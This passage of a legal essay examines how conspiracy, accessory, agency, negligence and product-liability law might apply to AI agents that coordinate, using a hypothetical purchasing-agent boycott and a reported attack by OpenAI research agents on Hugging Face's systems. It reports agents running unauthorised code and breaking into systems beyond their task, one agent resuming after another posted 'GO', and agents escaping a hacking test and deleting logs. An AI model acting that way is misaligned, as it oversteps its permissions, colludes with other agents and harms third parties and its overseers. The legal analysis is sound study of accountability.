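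Some cases of recruitment are clear. OpenAI describes an agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, reasoning that its task did not cover those systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on their shared board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the post as authorisation and carried on. An influence graph should flag the first agent's reading of that post. Other agents saw the same board and refused, one of them calling the attack "clearly unethical".

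These findings and the earlier board are strong evidence against a single origin. The tasks gave the agents a common aim, the founder's messages gave them a meeting place and probably a first lead, and the discoveries of 11 July gave them a reason to act at the same time. Removing the tasks would almost certainly have prevented the attack. To judge the effect of removing any of the messages, an investigator would have to ask whether another agent was about to write something similar.

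Replay could answer that question, but Wijk and colleagues had no access to the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. Rerunning tens of thousands of agents for several days would also be extremely expensive. A smaller test could use the 122 transcripts in the later dataset from GPT-5.6 Sol, which remained available. Investigators could restore some of those agents to the moment before they joined, remove either the assignments or the news about Hugging Face's servers from what they had read, and count how many still took part.

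## Conspiracy and joint enterprise: answering for what others did

Even a perfect replay would show only what caused an outcome. A court needs a legal rule to hold somebody responsible for it, and criminal law has two main ones for people who act together. Conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, while "joint enterprise" is a loose name for the rules on helping or encouraging somebody else to commit one. Courts and legislatures developed both for people, so how they apply depends largely on how much happened between humans and how much only between their agents.

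### The elements of conspiracy

Conspiracy in US federal law is an agreement between two or more people to do something the law prohibits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Conspiracy Law*, the crime is complete as soon as they agree, whether or not the plan succeeds. The general federal statute also requires an overt act, a step that at least one of them takes to carry out the plan. The step can be lawful, so posting a message could be enough. A jury may infer the agreement from what people did, but not merely from their association with each other. If there are only two parties and one is an undercover officer pretending to agree, there is no conspiracy.

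In England and Wales, the *Criminal Law Act 1977* defines conspiracy as an agreement on a course of conduct that, if carried out as the parties intend, will necessarily involve an offence by at least one of them. Conspiracy does not require an overt act to carry out the agreement.

Holding back an order is normally legal, so the buyers in the supplier example could be criminal conspirators only if agreeing to do it together was a crime. In the US it can be, because the Sherman Act, the main federal competition statute, prohibits conspiracies in restraint of trade and requires no overt act. In 1948 the Supreme Court applied it to sugar refiners who had agreed on what to pay beet growers. In England the buyers would probably not be guilty of conspiracy, because the criminal cartel offence covers what companies sell, not what they buy. They could still face fines under civil competition law.

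The table applies the American rule to several versions of the story. In each one, B holds its order after reading A's post.

| A's buyer | B's buyer | Did the two buyers agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Told A to organise a boycott | Told B to join one | Yes |
| Told A to organise a boycott | Found out on Thursday and kept holding | Probably, from Thursday |
| Told A to organise a boycott | Approved once it was over | No |
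| Told A to organise a boycott | Never knew | No |
| Foresaw a boycott but didn't ask for one | Never knew | No |
| Had no idea | Told B to join any boycott it found | No |

The first version is the easiest, because the agents only carry messages between people who want the same thing. In 2015 a seller of posters on Amazon's marketplace agreed to plead guilty to fixing prices with his competitors. The sellers had made the agreement themselves and he had programmed software to carry it out, so nobody had to establish whether the software intended anything.

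In the second version, B's buyer joins a conspiracy that is still running. To leave, a conspirator has to make the departure clear to the others or report the scheme to the authorities, so a company that found out and quietly placed its order again might still count as a member for a while. Approving the boycott after it has ended does not make a company a member, since there is nothing left to agree to.

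In the fifth version, foreseeing that A might ask for a boycott does not amount to the buyer agreeing to one. But if the buyer read A's post, saw competitors' agents answering it and left it up, a jury might infer a tacit agreement with any competitor who was also watching.

### Crimes committed by other conspirators

In US federal law, a conspirator can also be guilty of crimes that another member commits. The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946). Two brothers, Walter and Daniel Pinkerton, had agreed to deal in whiskey without paying the federal taxes. Walter alone committed the tax offences, and Daniel was in prison for something else during some of them. The court still upheld Daniel's convictions for those offences. It limited the rule to crimes that further the conspiracy, fall within the scope of the plan, and are consequences the conspirators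 could reasonably have foreseen.

Suppose the buyers who employ A and B agree to break into the supplier's ordering system and copy its price list. During the break-in, B's buyer also shuts down the production line. If B's buyer did this to hide the copying, a jury could find that the shutdown furthered the plan and that A's buyer should have foreseen it. A's buyer would then be guilty of the shutdown as well. If B's buyer did it because of an old quarrel with the factory manager, A's buyer would be guilty only of the break-in and the conspiracy.

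Under *Pinkerton*, one conspirator can be liable for another's crimes. If B had shut down the line against its instructions and without any human wanting it, no conspirator would have committed a crime for which the rule could make A's buyer liable. Prosecutors would first have to show that the shutdown was legally the act of B's buyer.

Justice Rutledge, dissenting in *Pinkerton*, objected that Daniel had only agreed to commit offences of the same general kind. He warned of "almost unlimited" responsibility for other people's acts once prosecutors prove an agreement. In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, Austin, Clement and colleagues (2025), acting on behalf of Deon Reese, asked the U.S. Supreme Court to overrule the decision, arguing that only legislatures may define crimes. The court declined to hear the case in January 2026, leaving the rule in place.

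Prosecutors can avoid *Pinkerton* by charging aiding and abetting, which doesn't require a conspiracy. The U.S. Department of Justice's *2482. Pinkerton Vs. Aiding And Abetting* explains that this charge covers anyone who consciously shares in a criminal act. It would apply to a buyer who knew about the shutdown and helped, but not to one who only should have foreseen it.

### One conspiracy or several

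The wider a conspiracy is, the more crimes each member may have to answer for, and one member's statements are often admissible against all the others. Defendants therefore have good reason to argue that prosecutors have joined several small conspiracies into a large one.

The leading case is *Kotteakos v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1946, on the same day as *Pinkerton*. A broker named Simon Brown got many customers housing loans by lying about what the money was for. Prosecutors charged 32 people with a single conspiracy, but the evidence showed at least eight separate groups that had dealt with Brown and mostly had no connection to one another. The court compared them to the spokes of a wheel without a rim, and overturned the convictions before it because the trial judge had told the jury there was only one conspiracy.

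In a chain, goods or tasks pass from one person to the next, and courts more readily find a single conspiracy because each link depends on the others. In *Blumenthal v. United States* (1947), a hidden owner sold whiskey above the legal price through a wholesaler and several salesmen. The U.S. Supreme Court treated what might have been two agreements as necessary steps in one plan. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts look for a common goal and consider the nature of the scheme and how far the participants overlap.

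We can apply this to the message board by assuming that the buyers read everything their agents read. If A had written privately to B and C, each might have thought it was doing A a favour, and there would be no rim. A public post asking everyone to hold could create a rim, because each reader learns that the others have received the same request and that the plan depends on them. D's position is weaker evidence of a single conspiracy, because D's buyer saw only that B was holding and might not have known that anyone had proposed a boycott. E's buyer is outside the wheel.

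### Joint enterprise before and after *Jogee*

English criminal law calls the person who commits a crime "the principal", but "perpetrator" is clearer here because an agent's principal is something different. Anyone who intentionally helps or encourages the perpetrator is an accessory and is guilty of the same offence.

From 1985 to 2016, the courts applied a harsher rule when two people set out to commit one crime and one of them committed another. If two burglars broke into a house and one killed the owner, the other was guilty of murder if he had foreseen that his partner might kill or seriously injure somebody and had carried on anyway. He did not have to want the killing or intend to help with it. The killer was guilty of murder only if he had intended to kill or cause serious injury, so less was needed to convict the accessory than the killer.

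The UK Supreme Court abolished this rule in *R v Jogee* (2016). Jogee had stood outside a house, shouting encouragement to a friend who was arguing with a man inside, and the friend stabbed the man to death. The court held that judges had made a mistake in 1985 by treating foresight as if it were intention. Foresight is now only evidence from which a jury may infer that the accessory intended to help. At a new trial, the jury convicted Jogee of manslaughter instead of murder.

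The intention can be conditional. Bank robbers who all mean to shoot if somebody resists each have the required intention, even if they hope nobody will.

In the break-in example, the old rule would probably have made A's buyer guilty of the shutdown for having foreseen that B's buyer might do it. Under *Jogee*, the result depends on what A's buyer intended:

- If A's buyer asked for the shutdown, or agreed to it in case the supplier noticed them, A's buyer is guilty of it.
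- If A's buyer foresaw it as a possibility, a jury may treat that as evidence of intention but doesn't have to.
- If A's buyer had no idea, A's buyer is guilty only of the break-in.

Under *Pinkerton*, unlike under *Jogee*, an American jury could convict the third buyer of the shutdown if a reasonable person would have foreseen it.

An accessory doesn't need to have agreed on anything with the perpetrator, and the prosecution doesn't have to prove that the accessory's encouragement had any effect. The UK Supreme Court points out that such proof would often be impossible, for example when many supporters are urging somebody on. An investigator would therefore need to show that B's buyer committed a crime with encouragement from A's buyer, but not that the crime depended on it. Liability does not extend to encouragement that has faded into the background by the time of the crime. The court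 recalls a case from 1672 in which three men rode out to commit robbery and one left before the others robbed anyone. He was not an accomplice. A request that has been on a board for weeks might raise the same question.

Reformers think the law still holds people liable for crimes in which they were only marginally involved. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Garnier used a probing amendment, a device for opening a debate, to propose that an accessory should have to make a "significant contribution" to the crime. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, left the subject out of its proposals on homicide because the rules on accessories apply to every kind of crime. If Parliament adopted Lord Garnier's wording, evidence of how much difference a post made would matter far more in criminal trials.

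### Acting together in civil law

Civil courts use similar words for different rules. A civil claimant wants compensation and has to prove the case only on the balance of probabilities, but must show a loss.

In England, people who commit a civil wrong together are joint tortfeasors. In *Fish & Fish v Sea Shepherd UK* (2015), which arose after activists freed tuna from a fish farm's cages near Malta, the Supreme Court set out the test for defendants who only helped. The defendant must have given more than trivial help to the person who committed the act, the two must have shared a common design that it should happen, and the act must have been a civil wrong. The defendant, a British charity, had raised £1,730 for the campaign and found two volunteers, which the majority thought was too little.

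American courts often follow a similar rule from the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of the law. The rule covers people who act on a common design, and those who give substantial help or encouragement to someone they know is committing a wrong. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court ruled that a terrorist group's use of social media services was not enough to make the companies responsible for the group's attack. The company that runs the message board could rely on that decision, unless it had done something more deliberate to help the boycott.

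"Joint enterprise" also has a narrow meaning in American civil law, mostly in car accident cases. It makes one person liable for another's carelessness if the two had an agreement, a common purpose, a shared financial interest in that purpose and an equal right of control. Five competing buyers would not qualify, because none of them can give orders to another's agent.

If the buyers did have a common design, the supplier could usually recover its whole loss from any one of them. That company could then ask the others to contribute, and a court might use the shares calculated earlier to help divide the bill. A common design also means the victim doesn't have to separate the contributions, which partly answers Srinivasan's objection that without a record of every handoff, a victim can hardly prove which agent in a chain did the damage. But somebody must still prove the common design, and the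 records are just as important for that.

The supplier would also need to identify a civil wrong. English law makes it very hard to sue over a combination that uses only lawful means, because its main purpose must be to injure the victim. In a 1942 case about Harris tweed, the House of Lords found no liability because the defendants' real purpose was to advance their own interests. Buyers who want cheaper parts would have the same defence. The supplier's better claim would be that the boycott broke competition law.

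### Can software agree or intend?

Agents can act in ways that lead juries to infer agreement between people. For example, agent A asks for a boycott, agent B replies that it will join, and both withhold their orders or urge others to do so. Their chains of thought may even contain a shared plan. They have agreed in an everyday sense, and an investigator can reasonably say so.

A conspiracy needs at least two persons, and the law doesn't recognise an agent as one. Existing exceptions suggest how courts might treat agents. Under the *Criminal Law Act 1977*, there is no conspiracy if the only other party is a child below the age of criminal responsibility, which is ten in England. A court can't convict an agent either, so by analogy A's buyer could not conspire with A. In 1966 an English judge held that a company could not conspire with the one man who ran it, because only one mind was involved.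 A prosecutor would face the same problem with the agents that attacked Hugging Face, since they all had one principal and no employee had agreed to the attack.

Most US states have adopted a model law under which two companies' software can form a binding contract without any human knowing about it. Contract law protects people who rely on what a company appears to promise through its systems, and a court can apply it without examining what anyone was thinking. But conspiracy is a crime because of what the parties were thinking, so the model law does not show that A and B can form a conspiracy for their principals in the same way.

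Even in contract law, courts that need to find a state of mind look for a human's. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades that two programs had made at about 250 times the market price after a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange argued that the other side had known the price was a mistake. The majority examined what the programmer had known from when he wrote the software up to the time of the trades, and found no such knowledge. That approach works well for a program that follows fixed rules. But nobody wrote a rule telling B to join a boycott, so the closest a court could come would be to examine its buyer's instruction, its operator's system prompt, and whatever those people learned later.

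### Innocent agency and one-sided conspiracy

If only one human had a guilty mind, innocent agency may fit better than conspiracy. Under this rule, someone who uses an innocent person to carry out a crime counts as having committed it. In an English case from 1840, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave a nurse poison and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on a shelf, and the nurse's five-year-old son gave it to the baby. The mother was guilty of murder, although she had not planned for the boy to be involved. US federal law has a similar rule for anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves.

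If A's buyer told A to break into the supplier's system, the buyer would be guilty of the break-in. Some lawyers would say that the buyer acted directly, using software as a mere tool, but the result would be the same. The 1840 case suggests that the buyer could be guilty even if A persuaded B to do the work, since the crime the buyer wanted would still have happened, though by an unexpected route.

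The rule covers far fewer cases if the buyer only foresaw the crime. English juries may infer intention when somebody knew that a result was virtually certain, so the replay figures could matter. A buyer who knew that A broke into systems in 99.9% of runs with the same instruction would have trouble denying that they intended the break-in. If the buyer knew the figure was 5%, they might have been reckless, but recklessness is not enough for crimes that require intention. A buyer who didn't foresee the crime isn't guilty under this rule.

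But innocent agency can't make the boycott itself a crime, because the crime under the Sherman Act is the agreement, and one buyer can't agree alone. Some American states have a partial answer because they follow the Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal law that treats conspiracy as one-sided. Somebody who sincerely agrees with an undercover officer is guilty even though the officer is pretending. If A's buyer believed that B's replies came from a person at company B, a prosecutor in such a state might argue that the buyer had done everything a conspirator does. The buyer's lawyer would reply that even a one-sided conspiracy requires a second person, and that B is not a person.

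Laws that prohibit the request itself avoid that argument. In England, the Serious Crime Act 2007 covers anyone who does something capable of encouraging an offence and intends to encourage it, whether or not anybody commits it. The UK Supreme Court noted in *Jogee* that Parliament had expressly provided that foresight alone does not establish this intention. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission has taken civil action against companies that invited a competitor to fix prices, without having to prove that the competitor accepted. These laws fit the case of a buyer who asked for a boycott that only software joined.

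### Competition law and shared platforms

Competition law has dealt for decades with invitations that reach many competitors at once. In 1934 the manager of two Texas cinema chains wrote to eight film distributors, demanding that they stop cheaper cinemas from showing their best films for less than 25 cents or as part of a double bill. Each copy of the letter listed all eight recipients, and the distributors largely complied. There was no evidence that they had discussed the letter with one another.

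In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court nevertheless found a conspiracy among the distributors. Each knew that the others had received the same invitation, each risked losing business if it acted alone, and all of them broke sharply with their usual practice. The Court held that knowing of the proposed plan and going along with it was enough. By these standards, B's hold looks suspicious if B urgently needed parts, because holding alone would only have hurt it. E's hold looks less suspicious because it made sense whatever anyone else did.

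The closest case to the message board is *Eturas*, which the European Court of Justice decided in 2016. Eturas ran an online booking system that many Lithuanian travel agencies used. In August 2009 it sent them a message through the system announcing that it would limit online discounts to 3%, and then built the limit into the software. An agency could still offer larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps. Lithuania's competition authority fined Eturas and 30 agencies.

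The court held that sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it. If an agency knew the message's content, a national court could presume that it had taken part in the scheme. The agency could rebut this presumption with evidence, for example that it had publicly objected, reported the message to the authorities or regularly given bigger discounts.

In the supplier case, a read event would prove that A's post had entered B's input, but not that anyone at company B knew about it. The same court considered a similar question six months later in *VM Remonts*, a Latvian case in which an outside contractor had prepared competing bids for three companies and copied prices from one to another. A company is liable for such a contractor's conduct only if the contractor worked under its direction or control, if the company knew of the scheme and meant to contribute, or if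 it could reasonably have foreseen the scheme and accepted the risk. An agent that runs on company B's instructions and permissions seems closer to working under B's direction or control than an independent contractor does. B's buyer might then be fined despite never having looked at the board. No court has yet applied the case to AI agents that recruited one another.

The largest test of these ideas in the US has been the litigation over RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) recounts that tenants sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and managers in late 2022 and early 2023. They alleged that the landlords had conspired through the software. A federal judge in Tennessee let the main case go ahead in December 2023. He found it significant that each landlord had allegedly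 given RealPage private data, knowing that RealPage required the same from the landlord's competitors and would use all of it to recommend rents. That alleged knowledge would connect the landlords to one another, forming the rim of the wheel.

The US government sued RealPage in 2024, and prosecutors said one landlord had raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting the company's software, according to ProPublica. The software may have contributed to the increase, but the landlord could have followed its advice without any understanding with competitors.

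Nearly all of this litigation has ended in settlements:

- In May 2026 a federal judge in North Carolina approved the government's settlement with RealPage, as reported by Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage must stop using competitors' confidential data to help landlords set rents, according to WSOC-TV.
- The Colorado Attorney General's *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026), filed in June, settled claims against one large landlord with no admission or finding that it had broken the law.
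- In October the Tennessee court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for tenants. The settling companies deny wrongdoing, and the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, notes that the court had not decided who was right.
- A group of states is still pursuing RealPage. It has told the North Carolina court that the federal settlement does not end its own claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

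RealPage therefore shows that a theory of conspiracy through shared software can survive long enough to produce large settlements, but not that it would succeed at trial. A federal judge in Nevada dismissed a similar case against Las Vegas hotels in 2024. The hotels had started using their pricing software at different times over about ten years, so the judge could not plausibly infer that they had accepted a common invitation. Purchasing agents that all hold within two hours of a post would give a court much stronger grounds for that inference.

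Some legislatures no longer want to depend on these inferences. California and New York passed laws against rent-setting software in October 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

### Arguments over extending the doctrines to agents

The main argument for extending conspiracy to AI agents is that companies could otherwise avoid liability by delegating to them. If five buyers would be guilty for agreeing to a boycott, it seems odd to excuse them because their agents agreed for them. Diamantis makes a general version of this argument in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020). A company usually commits a crime through an employee with a guilty mind, so replacing employees with software can leave no one with a guilty mind. He proposes that courts should sometimes treat a company's algorithms as part of the company's own mind.

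The proposal fits an agent that a company chose, configured and supervised. It is harder to defend for a buyer whose request for a lower price led to a boycott. A criminal conviction for B's reaction to a stranger's post would punish the company for something nobody there wanted or knew about. Supporters of extension can reply that companies are already liable for employees who disobey orders. That reply has some force, but the disobedient employee at least had a guilty mind, and a court can question the employee about it.

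A second argument comes from the reason the law punishes conspiracy. The US Supreme Court has said that people who act together are more likely to succeed and less likely to back out. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that this can be true of agents too, since one agent that had paused carried on after another told it to. But a criminal penalty can deter only those who understand and fear it, and here that means the principals and operators. If they knew nothing of the agreement, punishing them for it would have the same effect as punishing them for poor supervision.

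Hallevy, in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), borrows from the law on accomplices. If somebody uses an AI system to commit one crime and it commits another that was a natural and probable consequence, he would hold the user responsible for both. A buyer who sent A to copy the price list would then also answer for a foreseeable shutdown. American judges might find this rule familiar from *Pinkerton*. In England it would bring back, for crimes committed by software, much of the liability that *Jogee* abolished. A legislature adopting it there would have to explain why foresight should be enough to make someone liable for a machine's crime when it isn't enough for a human accomplice's.

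Opponents of extension also worry that it would reach too many people. On a busy board, nearly every agent has read and answered nearly every other, so a prosecutor could treat them all as one conspiracy. *Jogee* emphasises that guilt by association has no place in the common law, and *Kotteakos* reversed convictions because separate conspiracies had been tried as one, on a far smaller scale. One reply is to treat a human as a member only if they knew of the common plan. This would protect the buyers who never looked at the board, but it would also give them a reason not to look, unless the law treated deliberate ignorance as knowledge, as criminal courts already do in some cases.

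Harrington argues in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018) that searching for an agreement is the wrong approach to pricing programs that learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages. Their owners have no understanding with one another, so he thinks the conduct is legal under existing American law. He proposes banning pricing algorithms with certain properties, which regulators could test for by feeding a program different inputs. Agents based on language models, however, often write down what they are asking for, so there may be a proposal and an acceptance to read. Harrington's objection still applies in full to agents that match prices through public listings alone, as those in Anthropic's pricing game did.

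*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes holding those who use software to objective standards of behaviour, which avoids the question of what the software intends. On that view, it matters less whether A and B agreed than whether their companies took reasonable care over what they let the agents do. California has moved some way in this direction. Since January 2026, according to Srinivasan, a defendant there who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A's buyer can't use that excuse under the rule, but a prosecutor who alleges conspiracy must still find a second person who agreed.

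## When the principal or operator answers without any agreement

A company can be liable for what its AI agent did even if nobody there made an agreement with anyone. Conspiracy and joint enterprise depend on what people wanted or knew, but a claimant could also rely on agency law, negligence, product liability or a statutory duty. These claims usually lead to compensation, a fine or a court order, and each requires different evidence about the instruction.

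### Agency and vicarious liability

In law, an agent is a person, such as an employee, who acts for a principal and under the principal's control. An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their jobs, even if the employer was careful. If A were a human employee who had wronged the supplier, the supplier would only have to show that A was doing their job at the time, not that the instruction was at fault.

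An employer can be liable for an employee's act even if it had forbidden that act. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus company had forbidden its drivers to obstruct rival buses, but one did and caused an accident. The company was liable because he was still doing his job, however badly. The result is different when an employee acts for private reasons. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable when an employee with a grudge published his colleagues' payroll data.

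A resembles the bus driver, since it pursued the lower price its company wanted by a method nobody had approved. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also resemble him, since most of them were trying to do well on OpenAI's test. According to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" in the reports on the attack, they would read like an indictment with a confession in it.

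Courts can't simply hold a company vicariously liable for what its AI agent does, because vicarious liability requires a wrong by somebody who can commit one, and the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency* (2006) treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The company is instead responsible for its own use of the program. In 2024 Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that its chatbot was responsible for giving a customer wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay.

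If A is a tool, its company can't avoid liability by saying that A exceeded its authority. But the supplier then usually has to show that the company itself did something wrong, such as giving a careless instruction.

### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the supplier would have to prove that the company owed it a duty of care, that the company took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused a loss of a kind the duty covers.

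The American judge Learned Hand expressed the standard of care as a formula in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose a stopped line costs the supplier €50,000, and adding "don't contact other buyers" to the instruction would cut the risk from 5% to 1%. The extra words would then prevent an expected loss of 0.04 × €50,000, or €2,000, and they cost almost nothing to type. An operator that handles 1,000 such instructions a year could prevent €2 million in expected losses with one setting.

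A's buyer still has a defence if a reasonable buyer wouldn't have known that a purchasing agent might contact competitors. The supplier would therefore need more than the text of the instruction, such as A's manual, any earlier complaints, and any tests the operator had run.

A careless person is also not liable for unforeseeable harm. The *Restatement of Torts* gives the example of someone who carelessly hands a child a loaded gun, which the child drops on her foot. The danger was that the gun would go off, so the adult is not liable for the broken toe. A's buyer could argue that it did not know the supplier's software counted holds. That defence is weaker, because courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, and lost production is a natural result when several customers stop ordering at once.

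The supplier's biggest problem is that it lost only money. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), a contractor cut the power cable to an English steelworks. The steelworks recovered £368 for metal that spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on it, but nothing for the £1,767 it would have earned on four more batches. In 2019, California's Supreme Court similarly refused compensation to businesses that lost customers because of a gas leak but suffered no property damage. If stopping the production line had ruined half-finished parts, the supplier would have a better claim, but only for those parts and the profit on them.

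### Whether another company's agent breaks the chain

Even if A's buyer was careless, its lawyers could argue that B's decision to hold came between the instruction and the loss. Another person's free and informed choice can break the chain of causation, unless the risk of that choice was part of what made the defendant's conduct careless.

In *Scott v Shepherd* (1773), Shepherd threw a lighted firework into a covered market. A man threw it away from himself, another did the same, and it exploded in Scott's face. The court held Shepherd liable because the two men in between had acted to protect themselves and hadn't made a free choice.

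The House of Lords went further in *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970). Seven young offenders left an island camp at night while the three officers in charge were asleep, and damaged a yacht. The court held that the government could be liable even though the offenders had chosen to do this, because the officers were there to prevent exactly that. A company whose agents escape during a hacking test would find it hard to argue that its case was different.

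For the stopped line, a court would have to decide whose choice could count as the intervening one:

- **B's own choice.** B is not a legal person, so a court would probably treat its reaction as an event and ask whether it was foreseeable. Agents use the board to read posts and respond to them, so B's response was hardly extraordinary.
- **A choice by B's buyer.** If B's buyer read A's post and confirmed the hold, a person made an independent decision, and A's buyer has a much better defence. If nobody at company B looked, no person chose anything between the post and the hold.
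- **Company B's decision to connect B to the board.** This happened before A wrote its post, so it didn't intervene. It may be a separate act of carelessness, for which company B should bear part of the loss.

A stranger who plants a prompt injection in A's input acts deliberately. But operators know about such attacks, so a court might treat the stranger like the young offenders.

The law here is unsettled. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that Anthropic regards liability for autonomous AI as an open question.

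Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously. This stops a company from blaming its own agent, but the wording seems to let it blame another agent that it neither built nor used. Defendants can also still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

### Product liability

Under strict product liability, a claimant has to prove that a product was defective and caused harm, but not that the maker was careless. The instruction then matters mainly as evidence of how someone used the product. If a buyer makes an ordinary request for a lower price and A responds by recruiting competitors, the supplier can argue that the model is defective. If the buyer had told A to organise a boycott, the developer could blame misuse. It could also blame an operator that had removed the model's safeguards.

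American courts are still working out how far these rules apply to chatbots. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI over psychological harm that ChatGPT allegedly caused, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Plaintiffs can plead several theories at once. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes strict liability claims for defective design and failure to warn, and negligence claims on the same two grounds. The negligence claims may survive even if a judge decides that ChatGPT isn't a product.

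The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party also contributed to the harm, which would help victims when several agents were involved.

However, only individuals can claim under the directive, and American strict liability doesn't normally cover a business's lost profits alone. The supplier's claim would probably fail under both, but a claim by someone physically injured by a group of agents might succeed.

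### When several causes are possible

In most civil cases, a claimant must show that the defendant more likely than not caused the loss. The two-thirds estimate for readers of A's post would meet that test, but an estimate of 27% would not. A claimant who meets the test normally recovers the whole loss and one who fails it gets nothing, so a small change in the estimate can decide whether the claimant recovers anything.

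The but-for test gives an awkward answer for C, D and E, because the line would still have been lost if only one of them had ordered. The *Restatement of Torts* addresses this with the example of three people who carelessly lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain. The car rolls over, and each person's push counts as a cause even though two would have been enough. C's hold would count in the same way, but company C would be liable only if it had also done something wrong.

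It can also be impossible to tell which one of several defendants caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly in the same direction and a pellet hit their companion in the eye. Each was equally likely to have fired it, so the companion couldn't show that either one probably had. California's Supreme Court shifted the burden of proof to the hunters, making each liable unless he could show that the pellet wasn't his.

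Suppose A and F had both posted requests, and B read just one of them before its log disappeared. If both companies had been careless, the supplier could ask a court to make each prove that its post wasn't the one B read. The rule wouldn't help the supplier against E's buyer, who did nothing wrong, or help it identify one careless company among 80 if the other 79 had been careful.

The same court went further in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a case about a drug that many companies had made to the same formula. It held that a woman who couldn't identify the maker of the pills her mother had taken could recover from each company according to its share of the market. This approach suits interchangeable pills, but two agents with different instructions and permissions create different risks, so market share would be a poor measure of how likely each was to have done the damage.

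Once several parties are liable, a court has to divide the loss. Suppose the supplier lost €100,000 and a jury assigns 40% of the fault to A's operator, 20% to A's principal, 10% to the board's operator and 30% to the supplier for its automatic stop. The supplier can recover at most €70,000. If A's operator is bankrupt and each defendant pays only its own share, the supplier gets €30,000. If the defendants are jointly liable, it can collect the €70,000 from either of the other two. The jury's percentages reflect how careless each party was as well as how much it contributed, so the Shapley shares could help set them but not replace them.

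### Lost and destroyed logs

Courts have long been suspicious of people who withhold evidence. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, who kept the stones. Because the goldsmith wouldn't produce them, the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality.

Modern rules are more cautious about computer records. In US federal courts, a company must take reasonable steps to keep relevant data once it expects a lawsuit. A judge may tell the jury to assume that lost data was unfavourable only if the company intended to deprive its opponent of it. If the company was merely careless, the judge may order only what is needed to cure the opponent's disadvantage. An operator would probably face no penalty if it deleted its logs after six months under a routine policy, before any dispute.

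OpenAI's duty to preserve evidence of the Hugging Face attack is hard to dispute from early August, when fifteen state attorneys general told it to keep everything relating to the attack. That included records of other accounts or services the agents had used, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The board that agents had used in June was already gone by then, because OpenAI had replaced the server on 6 July. The attack hadn't happened yet on that date, so a claimant would have trouble proving that OpenAI meant to destroy evidence of it.

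Two gaps are harder to deal with. If an agent deletes its own log, it is unclear whether a court would treat the agent's purpose as its company's intention. The rules on lost data also don't apply to a read event that nobody recorded, because there was no record to lose.

The EU's directive is tougher on defendants. If a manufacturer fails to disclose evidence when ordered to by a court, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can try to prove otherwise. This gives developers a clearer reason to keep records than American rules do.

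### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face is the obvious claimant, but it has not sued. Its chief executive asked OpenAI for every execution trace from the agents and for $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither request when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued instead, filing its complaint in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone to access it. It also alleges that OpenAI took or used data and introduced harmful code. LASST is suing under the state's Unfair Competition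 Law rather than for negligence. That law lets private parties sue over business practices that break other laws.

LASST wants an injunction, a court order that would bar OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, either directly or through its agents. It asks for no damages. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson called the attack "a serious incident" but the lawsuit "completely without merit". The case is still at an early stage.

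OpenAI can challenge LASST's right to sue. A private claimant under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, and LASST says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public instead of working on other projects. California's Supreme Court accepted a comparable argument from a doctors' association in 2023. But section 1714.46 refers to harm to the plaintiff, and the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI could argue the section doesn't apply to staff time LASST chose to spend.

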